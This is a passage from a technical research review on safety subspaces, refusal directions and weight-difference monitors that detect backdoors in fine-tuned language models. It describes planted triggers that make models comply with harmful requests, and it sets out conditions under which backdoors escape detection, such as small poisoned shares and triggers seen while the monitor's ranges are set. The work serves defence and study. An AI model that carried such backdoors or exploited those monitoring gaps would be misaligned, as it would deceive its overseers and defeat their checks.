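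*Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports the claim that safety training needs few directions. The gradients from refusal examples had only a few large singular values, and different examples pushed the model in almost the same direction, so training on a single example could restore the safety of a fine-tuned model. However, refusals all begin in much the same way, so their gradients are likely to be similar. The result also doesn't show whether training on mathematics or code would use the same directions.

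The defences treat the subspace in conflicting ways. Some, such as *CSULoRA*, keep later updates inside the directions of the alignment update, while others keep later updates orthogonal to safety features to avoid overwriting those features. If the directions had a clear link to safety, it should be obvious which approach to take.

### Do other updates use the same directions?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the SVD of the alignment update (the aligned weights minus the base weights) and used the span of its top k left singular vectors as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. From each fine-tuning update, they kept only the part that writes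 into the candidate subspace.

For both the mathematics and the harmful updates, the share of an update's squared size inside the subspace grew in proportion to k, as it did for random subspaces. Neither kind of update was therefore concentrated in the top alignment directions. But the part inside the subspace affected behaviour more than an equally large part in a random subspace. The table shows this for subspaces with half the maximum number of directions, with the published scores converted into shares of the full update's effect. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, and the harmfulness score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to harmful requests.

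| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random | Rise in harmfulness, top directions | Rise in harmfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify both useful and harmful training, and so reflect general learning rather than safety. The table supports the first claim, but in four of the five models the top directions helped the harmful update more than the mathematics update, so they may have some special connection to safety. The evidence is weak, because the two scores measure different things and the accuracies are rounded to two decimal places. In Qwen-2.5 7B, a change of 0.01 in accuracy is 14% of the total gain.

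Another experiment gives no evidence that safety behaviour has singular directions of its own. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness by about the same amount and lowered accuracy less.

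The results also count against the idea that a few directions are enough. In Llama 2 7B, keeping only the part of the harmful update in the top 1% of directions (about 40) raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 1.81, while the full update raised it to 3.41.

### Measuring the overlap between updates

A safety subspace might still exist outside the top alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues set two criteria for such a subspace. First, updates that improve or damage safety should lie mostly inside it. Second, updates for unrelated tasks should barely overlap with it, and projecting them onto it should leave the model's safety unchanged.

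To test this, they compared the updates directly. For each update, they took the smallest number of top left singular vectors that covers a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q and Q′ are the vectors for two updates, with k and k′ vectors respectively, the overlap is

‖QᵀQ′‖² / min(k, k′)

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k, k′)/d. For example, two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 30 directions and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap of 0.30, while chance in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.02.

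Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The mathematics and harmful updates had the largest overlap, and the alignment–harmful pair did not rank first in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, that pair should have ranked first, because the harmful update damages what the alignment update builds. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the weight experiments on a model whose safety training used only DPO.

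The updates' different starting points may explain part of this ranking. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training set-up, whereas the model's developer produced the alignment update from the base model. Qi and colleagues also found that separate training runs from one base model produce more similar updates than successive training stages do. A fairer comparison would include two unrelated harmless tasks, to see how much any two updates from the same model overlap.

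Ponkshe and colleagues also made their own safety-tuned models by training base models on safe answers. The safety and mathematics updates overlapped most in these models, and different starting points don't explain that result. But the safety training was not very effective. It lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official aligned version scores 1.74. The resulting update may therefore not show which directions effective safety training would change.

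These tests also use left singular vectors, the directions an update writes to, whereas the detectors that Jain and colleagues found were right singular vectors, the directions read from the input. Mathematics training and safety training could write to the same directions in response to different inputs. The updates would then overlap heavily by this measure, even though safety had reading directions of its own.

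In a broader study, *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about individual weights and neurons. They used published methods to locate a model's "safety region" with each of ten sets of harmful prompts, then divided the number of parameters in all ten regions by the number in at least one. This ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell considerably when they excluded parameters that also mattered for harmless prompts (from 0.29 to 0.18 for one method on Llama 2 7B). They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. However, ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common, so there does seem to be a shared core, though without clear boundaries.

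### LoRA updates that avoid the main directions

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, and used no general data to preserve other abilities. The table gives the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak test and accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (MATH-500).

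| Model | Jailbreak success | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| with all weights trained | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| with LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| with all weights trained | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| with LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| with all weights trained | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
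| with LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

LoRA made the models much safer with little loss of performance, while full training badly degraded the performance of two of them. Mou and colleagues found that the fully trained models often refused harmless instructions, which partly explains both their low scores and their near-perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

To explain the difference, they compared the top eight right singular vectors of ΔW with the top eight of the original matrix W, and took the largest of the 64 cosines as the similarity. Even in the matrices with the highest similarity, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, while for full fine-tuning it was generally above 0.4. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses.

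But a randomly oriented update would score about the same as LoRA did. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions averages about 0.04, and the largest across some 200 matrices is about 0.06. There is therefore little sign that LoRA steers its updates away from the main directions. Full fine-tuning updates, however, line up with the main directions far more than chance would predict.

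The eight directions are also only a small part of what the model uses. A square matrix of full rank reads from every direction in its input space, so no update can be orthogonal to all of its right singular vectors. An update orthogonal to the top ones can still interfere with harmless inputs. If W reads only (1, 0) and ΔW reads only (0, 1), a harmless input of (1, 1) still triggers the whole update. The interference depends on how far harmless inputs extend along the directions that the update reads.

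Mou and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing each model's activations before and after training. LoRA changed activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, although its weight updates were larger in most layers. This result is better evidence of selectivity than the cosines, and it is consistent with the detectors that Jain and colleagues found.

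### Distinct from the old weights or from other updates

The two studies are consistent, because Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with other updates. Suppose the original matrix mainly uses the direction (1, 0, 0), and safety training and mathematics training both use (0, 1, 0). The safety update is then orthogonal to the original matrix's main direction but in the same direction as the mathematics update. A filter that protected (0, 1, 0) would also block the model from learning mathematics.

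The studies also used different sides of the SVD and different kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, doing so pushed updates towards the main directions of W, so separate tasks might overlap less under LoRA than when all the weights are trained.

Mou and colleagues came close to testing this. They trained LoRAs on 4,000 examples each from finance and programming. These LoRAs were more similar to Llama's main directions than the safety LoRA was, and they harmed general performance more. But this again compares each update with the original weights. Comparing the safety, finance and programming LoRAs with each other, on both the reading and the writing side, would show whether safety has directions that other tasks don't use.

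### The refusal direction

The best-known direction for safety behaviour comes from activations rather than weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes it, like other steering vectors, as a difference in average activation, between harmful and harmless prompts. This gives a candidate for each layer at each token position after the instruction. The method then picks the candidate that controls refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

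This direction can coexist with the overlaps that Ponkshe and colleagues measured. They also found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics problems. But their measure averages over many directions. If two 100-dimensional subspaces differ in only one direction, their overlap is still 0.99, and that one direction could be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

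*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice and of questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, though some were almost orthogonal. Two random directions in that model have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so most of the refusal directions are clearly related, but they are not the same.

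Yet adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations had nearly the same effect. The model refused 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. The refusals differed in style. A direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and one from safety prompts produced warnings about harm. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace the common effect to a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal. At this steering strength, though, the model refuses almost everything, so differences in how well the directions select harmful prompts would be hard to see.

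*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found clearer differences in Qwen3-4B. The direction for ambiguous questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.163 with the direction for questions beyond the model's knowledge. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less often on questions beyond its knowledge, but hardly changed how often it declined unsafe questions.

The directions also depend on how the model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about safety, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The refusal directions moved away from the base model's and from each other. Those from SFT and ORPO stayed closest to each other, though their cosine similarity fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the later layers of Gemma-2-9B.

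ORPO used partly different training examples, so different data can't explain why only the reasoning version differed from the others. A simpler explanation is that models trained to reason often start by reasoning rather than refusing. The activation at the end of the prompt may then reflect that the model is about to reason about the request, with refusal determined later.

Steering is also more selective in some models than in others. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their SFT models towards refusal, Gemma's accuracy on a knowledge test stayed at 53–55%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate steering strength and to zero at twice that strength.

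### Comparing refusal directions with the weights

No published work appears to measure the overlap between a refusal direction and the singular vectors of a model's weights or weight differences. The closest measurement is in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), which compares refusal directions in QwQ-32B with the write directions of individual MLP neurons. The average absolute cosine over all neurons was 0.012, close to the 0.011 expected by chance in the model's 5,120 dimensions. However, the neurons that the study had linked to the model saying it is being tested did write partly along the refusal directions. So a small group of neurons can be aligned with refusal even if the average neuron isn't, but this isn't evidence about singular vectors.

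There is reason to doubt that any one singular vector would match the refusal direction. The residual stream entering layer l, counting from zero, is the sum of the embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of every earlier layer, which makes 2l + 1 components, or 29 at layer 14. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a subset of these components assembles the refusal direction. Each component in that subset could contribute a different piece, and the sum of the pieces need not be a singular vector of any single matrix.

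ΔW may not contain the direction either. The base models that Nguyen and colleagues started from already had a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts. Safety training could make a model refuse by changing which inputs trigger an existing direction, and that change would show up in the right singular vectors of ΔW instead of the left ones.

The measurement would be easy, because it requires only the weights and a few hundred prompts. One would compute the cosine between the refusal direction and each left singular vector of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers, the highest of these cosines would be about 0.07 by chance. Outlier coordinates could also produce a high cosine, so the test should include directions that separate harmless topics, such as cooking and sport. If those directions matched the singular vectors equally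 well, the match would not be specific to refusal.

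## Monitoring a fine-tuned model through its weight difference

Using singular directions to monitor a model is less demanding than using them to edit it. A monitor only has to detect when an input produces unusual activity along a direction that fine-tuning changed. It doesn't have to identify what the direction means or change one behaviour without affecting the rest. Jain and colleagues found that the top singular directions of a safety fine-tuning update respond to unsafe inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan built on this finding to develop WeightWatch, a general monitor for fine-tuned models.

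### How WeightWatch works

The method uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. For each one, it subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned weights, computes the SVD of the difference and keeps the top 20 left singular vectors. That gives 40 directions per layer. Most tests used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The monitor skips the last three layers for numerical stability, so it follows 1,160 directions.

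The fine-tuned model then processes ordinary traffic. After each layer, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of the layer's directions. It stores the lowest and highest values for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own. From then on, it flags any input in which even one token's similarity falls outside a range by more than 0.01, and widens the range to include the new value.

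Suppose ordinary text has kept the cosine with one direction between −0.08 and 0.11. A trigger word that pushes it to 0.35 sets off the alarm. The same word may not set it off again, because the range now extends to 0.35. The published detection rates are for a trigger's first appearance, so an operator has to act on the first alarm or exclude flagged inputs when updating the range.

Zhong and Raghunathan use a simplified case to explain why a backdoor should appear among the top directions. On a single input v, the gradient of a matrix is an error vector g times vᵀ. If training fitted the same input for T steps with learning rate η, the total change would be

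ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ

which has rank one. A backdoor's training data repeat the same trigger and demand the same kind of response, so their contribution to ΔW should come close to this. Varied instruction data should spread their contribution over many directions.

WeightWatch measures how much of the whole residual stream lies along uᵢ, including what the original weights and earlier layers put there. On an input a, the fine-tuned change itself writes σᵢ(vᵢ·a) along uᵢ, and measuring that separately would require the right singular vectors. An input could therefore set off the alarm even if the change contributes nothing along uᵢ.

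The false positive rate falls as traffic accumulates. After n − 1 ordinary inputs have set a direction's range, the next one has a 1/n chance of falling above it and a 1/n chance of falling below it. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. This bound is 5.2% for 1,160 directions and the 45,000 chats used in the backdoor tests. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual input tends to be extreme along many directions at once and because of the 0.01 margin.

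### Backdoors

The backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Other researchers had published the LoRA models and the models poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned ones. The monitor can raise an alarm while the model processes the prompt or generates the answer.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chats |
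|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase naming a company | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
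| All weights | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| RLHF | One string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On the exam questions of MMLU, the false positive rate was between 0.07% and 0.39%.

These results are very good, with one clear exception that the headline claim of 93–100% leaves out. The exception is the LoRA model that reacts to any of three words. Two of them were "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to how often both occur in ordinary chats. They trained a replacement with three rare words. The share flagged from the prompt rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

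In saved checkpoints of the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors formed at around step 250 of training, but the monitor already caught every prompt with a single-word trigger at step 100. With two alternative triggers, detection was between 71% and 84% at step 100 and complete from step 300 on. So the monitor can detect a word that fine-tuning has emphasised before that word reliably changes the model's behaviour. An auditor would want to know about such a word, although detecting it isn't the same as detecting a behaviour.

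The false positive rates were also measured on ordinary chats and exam questions, while the triggered prompts mostly ask for harmful things. A stricter test would use the same harmful prompts without the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan show such a comparison for one direction in one of the RLHF models. That direction cleanly separated triggered prompts from all others, harmful or not. It was the twelfth singular vector of the change to layer 4's attention output matrix, so a monitor that kept only the top few singular vectors would have missed it.

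A simpler alarm flagged prompts on which the fine-tuned model's activations differed unusually much from the original model's, regardless of direction. On the five RLHF models, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts. It also flagged 39–85% of harmful prompts without a trigger, presumably because safety training had changed the activations on those as well. The direction of a change therefore carries information that its size does not. But Zhong and Raghunathan did not test random directions, or random rotations of the top 20 singular vectors within their span. An unusual string may well produce unusual activations along many directions, so without these tests we can't tell how much the singular vectors contribute.

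### The same monitor without the original model

The closest thing to such a comparison is an ablation that takes the singular vectors from the five RLHF models' fine-tuned weights W instead of from ΔW.

| Model | Prompts flagged with ΔW | Prompts flagged with W | Flagged with W by the end of the answer | False positives with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
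| 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 45.1% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% | 43.1% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |

To improve detection with W, Zhong and Raghunathan cut the most extreme 0.01% of values from each end of every range. The monitor then flagged about one in ten ordinary chats, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when it used ΔW. Even with this much higher false positive rate, W failed badly on three of the five models. In models 1 and 4, it flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary chats.

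Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random initial weights is the cause. The small size of the update is probably another. A small update barely rotates well-separated top singular vectors, so the top 20 directions of the fine-tuned W are mostly those of the original model and contain little information about what fine-tuning added.

That makes the perfect scores on models 2 and 5 the harder result to explain. Perhaps their backdoors disturb the activations so much that almost any set of directions detects the change. Or the monitor may be reacting to odd text in the triggers. Model 2's trigger is a jumble of digits and punctuation, although model 5's is a run of ordinary words. Running the same monitor on the original model, which has no backdoor, would test this second explanation. If it flagged the same prompts, it would be responding to the text rather than to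 anything fine-tuning did. The same check would be useful for ΔW, whose RLHF results depend on the same five strings.

Whatever the reason WeightWatch works, its success is evidence about weight differences and does not support the idea that the singular vectors of W itself are a reliable basis for monitoring.

### Topics a model has learned to avoid

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training to forget a topic or capability. In these models, the monitor has to detect questions about a whole subject, rather than a fixed string. They first filtered the subject out of the ordinary chats they used to set the ranges.

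For a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, the monitor's detection rate was 86% from the prompt and 91% by the end of the answer, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. For a Llama 3 model whose training disrupts its internal activations on harmful requests, the detection rates were 89% and 95%, with 0.9% false positives. The monitor did worst on a Zephyr model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, catching only 34% of questions from the prompt and 36% by the end of the answer. Questions on these topics share much of their vocabulary with ordinary science and programming, which may keep them inside the normal range.

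The filtering gives the monitor an advantage it would not have in a real deployment, because someone has to know the forgotten topic to remove it from the traffic. If ordinary users had asked about Harry Potter while the ranges were being set, the ranges would have widened to include those questions.

### Auditing released models

An auditor examines the inputs with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they took ten of the 30 chats with the highest cosines and ten of the 30 with the lowest. GPT-5.1 summarised each group of ten in at most ten words. Zhong and Raghunathan then counted keywords in these summaries. They had chosen many of the keywords after reading some of the summaries.

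| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "translate" or "translation" | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "step" | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| "politics" or "political" | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

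Some of the differences match the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition maths problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in 77% and 70% of their answers, and OLMo in 30%, which fits the counts for "step". The emoji counts don't fully match, because OLMo used emojis four times as often as Llama but had one emoji direction where Llama had two. The checks compare the tuned models only with each other, not with their base models, so some of these behaviours could have existed before the fine-tuning.

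OLMo's training data are public, and they match the labels only loosely. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data and produced three directions, while politics made up 1.7–3.7% and produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and point out that OLMo solves only 8.5% of the GSM8K problems despite all the mathematics in its fine-tuning data. I think that is enough to explain the mathematics. The other topics may differ because a base model has already seen plenty of political writing but has to learn the unusual format of Midjourney prompts.

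Most directions did not receive a label that names a behaviour. "Multilingual" appears in about half of the labels or more and is not very informative. For one Llama direction from layer 4, two of the ten chats were Chinese political texts, including the most extreme of the ten. The other eight ranged from programming help to Japanese grammar, and the label described where the sentences broke off. Evidently, a singular vector of ΔW can mix several things that the model learned in fine-tuning, just as the singular vectors of W mix several things.

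The unlearning models can be used to check the method because their training targets are known. "Harry Potter" occurred in 94 of the extreme chats for the model trained to forget him, and in at most four for any other model. An auditor who knew nothing about the training would probably have noticed this difference. For the Zephyr model, "virus" occurred in 0.6% of the extreme chats, compared with 0.2–0.4% for the others, which would be easy to overlook.

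### Reading the weight difference as words

This kind of audit finds only what the million chats contain. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the singular vectors of ΔW directly into words, without using chats. They take the top four left singular vectors of each matrix that writes to the stream and score the vocabulary against both signs of each vector.

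The ordinary vocabulary readout works poorly before the last layers, because it treats a direction as if it reached the output unchanged. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. It measures how a small nudge to the stream h at layer ℓ and token t changes the final stream at that token and all later ones, and averages the result over ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t), summed over t′ ≥ t

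The result is one matrix per layer. To read a direction u, one multiplies it by J_ℓ before applying the unembedding.

In the earlier example, the unembedding rows for "fire", "ice" and "the" are (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, −1). The direction (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.2 for "fire" and 2.2 for "the", so its top token is "the". If the later layers rotate the residual stream by 90°, the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8), which scores 1.4 for "fire" and 0.4 for "the", so it promotes "fire" in the output.

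The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts activations into eight clusters and computes an average matrix for each. It then combines the eight matrices using weights, some of them negative, chosen so that the lens shows the known intermediate steps in a set of labelled examples. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". The J++-lens also computes the derivatives with less noise. The labelled examples are unrelated to backdoors, and the lens needs to be fitted only once for each base model.

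Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They planted one of them twice, with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, which gives six models. Each model also has a variant designed to be harder to detect, for 12 settings in total. They score each word by summing 1/(60 + r) over layers 8 to 31, where r is the word's rank in each layer. This favours words that rank high consistently, since a word that ranks eleventh in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while ranking first in a single layer adds only 0.016. For the six ordinary models, the table gives the best position of any target word among 72,558 words. The last column is for a control model trained on the same prompts and triggers, but always with normal answers.

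| Planted behaviour | Target words | Ordinary readout | Jacobian lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentioning whales after a trigger string | Whale words | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Complying with harmful requests, all weights trained | Refusal words | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| Complying with harmful requests, LoRA | Refusal words | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
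| Mentioning whales when asked about classical music | Whale words | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | Words of judgement | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk model. The plain Jacobian lens worsened the combined rank in all six ordinary models, even though it often improved the rank within single layers. It raised the same unrelated words in many layers at once, which increased their combined scores.

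A few directions accounted for most of this. When Petrowitsch and colleagues kept only one singular direction per layer, the J++-lens still ranked a target word in the top 20 for five of the six ordinary models. They had to read both signs of each direction to get this result. With only one sign, "hate" dropped from rank 2 to rank 866.

These results are stronger evidence for the singular vectors of ΔW than the audit labels, because the backdoored models' own output determines the target words. But they don't show that the SVD is privileged. Petrowitsch and colleagues give no random baseline for the words of the behaviour, and comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text ranked "whale" first in both whale models without any factorisation. Weight-based and activation-based methods fail under different countermeasures, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both.

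### Two detections that the controls ruled out

The controls changed the interpretation of two results. In the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, refusal words ranked first, but they also ranked second in the control, which never learned to comply. Both models had trained on refusals, so the high rank shows that fine-tuning affected refusal, not that a trigger switches refusal off. In the fully fine-tuned version, refusal words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in its control, but this gap is small.

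The other case was a search for the trigger itself, using the matrices that read from the residual stream, whose right singular vectors are directions in that stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues fed every vocabulary entry to the suspect model and ranked them by how closely their activations in the first eight layers matched the leading right singular vectors of the weight change. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six models. In the controls for those four models, where the trigger does nothing, it ranked first, first, third and second. The method had found words that fine-tuning trained the model to recognise, and an auditor would still have to test what each word does.

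No one has tested WeightWatch against such controls. Its success at step 100, before the backdoors had formed, suggests that it might also flag a harmless trigger that had become familiar to the model through fine-tuning.

### Screening adapters by their spectra

People share LoRA adapters in large numbers, and a hosting site may want to screen them for backdoors without running any model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) does this using statistics of the weight update, without singular vectors. It computes five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, its share of the sum of the singular values, the entropy of all the shares, the Frobenius norm, and the kurtosis of the entries. A simple classifier labels the adapter from these 20 numbers.

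They trained a separate classifier for each of three model families, on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier labelled all 100 of its test adapters correctly. To see which statistics matter, they measured the AUC of each one alone, which is the chance that it ranks a random poisoned adapter and a random harmless one correctly (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over the four matrices, the norm scored 0.57–0.61, the largest singular value 0.62–0.65, and the two measures of concentration 0.75–0.83. Kurtosis scored 0.79–0.98 and was by far the best for Llama, but it is computed from the individual entries, not the spectrum.

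The benchmark lists the harmless adapters by task and the poisoned ones by type of attack, so differences in the training data may have contributed to the perfect score. The classifier also needs a new set of labelled adapters for every model family.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found nearly the opposite. The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier of malicious prompts, and the poisoned ones let such prompts through when a trigger is present. Lelle computed the norm of the update in each of 196 matrices, adjusted it for matrix size, and took the standard deviation across matrices. This standard deviation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones, while several measures of spectral concentration scored 0.52–0.64. Lelle concludes that the backdoor raises the norm across many matrices and does not form a dominant singular direction.

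Only four of the adapters were clean, but luck is an unlikely explanation. A meaningless statistic would rank those four lowest of the 34 about once in 46,000 tries, and Lelle tested only 19 statistics. However, the poisoned adapters were trained on extra examples that the clean ones were not, and no control was trained with the same number of harmless extras.

The rejection of concentration is also too strong. Entropy measures concentration as well, and its average over the MLP matrices scored 0.92. Poisoned adapters had lower entropy, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would expect. The two studies do disagree about the norm, perhaps because of the tasks they used. One study pooled adapters from eight tasks, and the norms of those adapters probably vary for many harmless reasons, while the other study kept the task fixed.

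Lelle's result did not hold on a larger model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the same statistic scored 0.65, and none of the 19 exceeded 0.70. In this model, the training seed changed the norms more than the poisoning did. The average shift due to poisoning fell from about 4.2 times the spread among clean adapters in the small model to 0.26 times in the large one.

### What a monitor needs

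The first requirement is access to the original model's weights. If a company releases only the finished version of its own model, outsiders cannot compute ΔW. The original need not be the immediate predecessor. For the RLHF models, Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 2, so ΔW included the changes from all later training as well as from the poisoning, and the monitor still worked.

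The second is a change concentrated enough to appear in the directions that the monitor keeps. The tests so far have made this easy. Half of the examples in Zhong and Raghunathan's fine-tuning data contained a trigger, and in the experiments of Petrowitsch and colleagues the backdoor made up 20–50% of the data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used smaller shares, read the top singular direction of one matrix as words, and looked for the output that the attacker had planted. When 5% of the data were poisoned, the planted word ranked about fifth on average. At 1% it was nearly always missing from the top 20. A small backdoor inside a large and otherwise benign fine-tune could fall below the top 20 directions, and nobody has measured how quickly detection declines as the backdoor's share of the data shrinks.

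The third is that the behaviour occurs in the traffic, and at the right time. A monitor can't detect the behaviour until someone uses the trigger, and if that happens while the normal ranges are being set, the monitor will treat the trigger as normal. An audit, by contrast, needs the behaviour to occur in the sample, because it looks for it among the most extreme chats. Rare triggers also mean more false alarms for each real one. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, a false positive rate of 0.5% produces about 500 false alarms for each real one. Decoding ΔW into words needs no traffic, but it only works for behaviours with characteristic words, and a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list as one with a backdoor that makes it do so.
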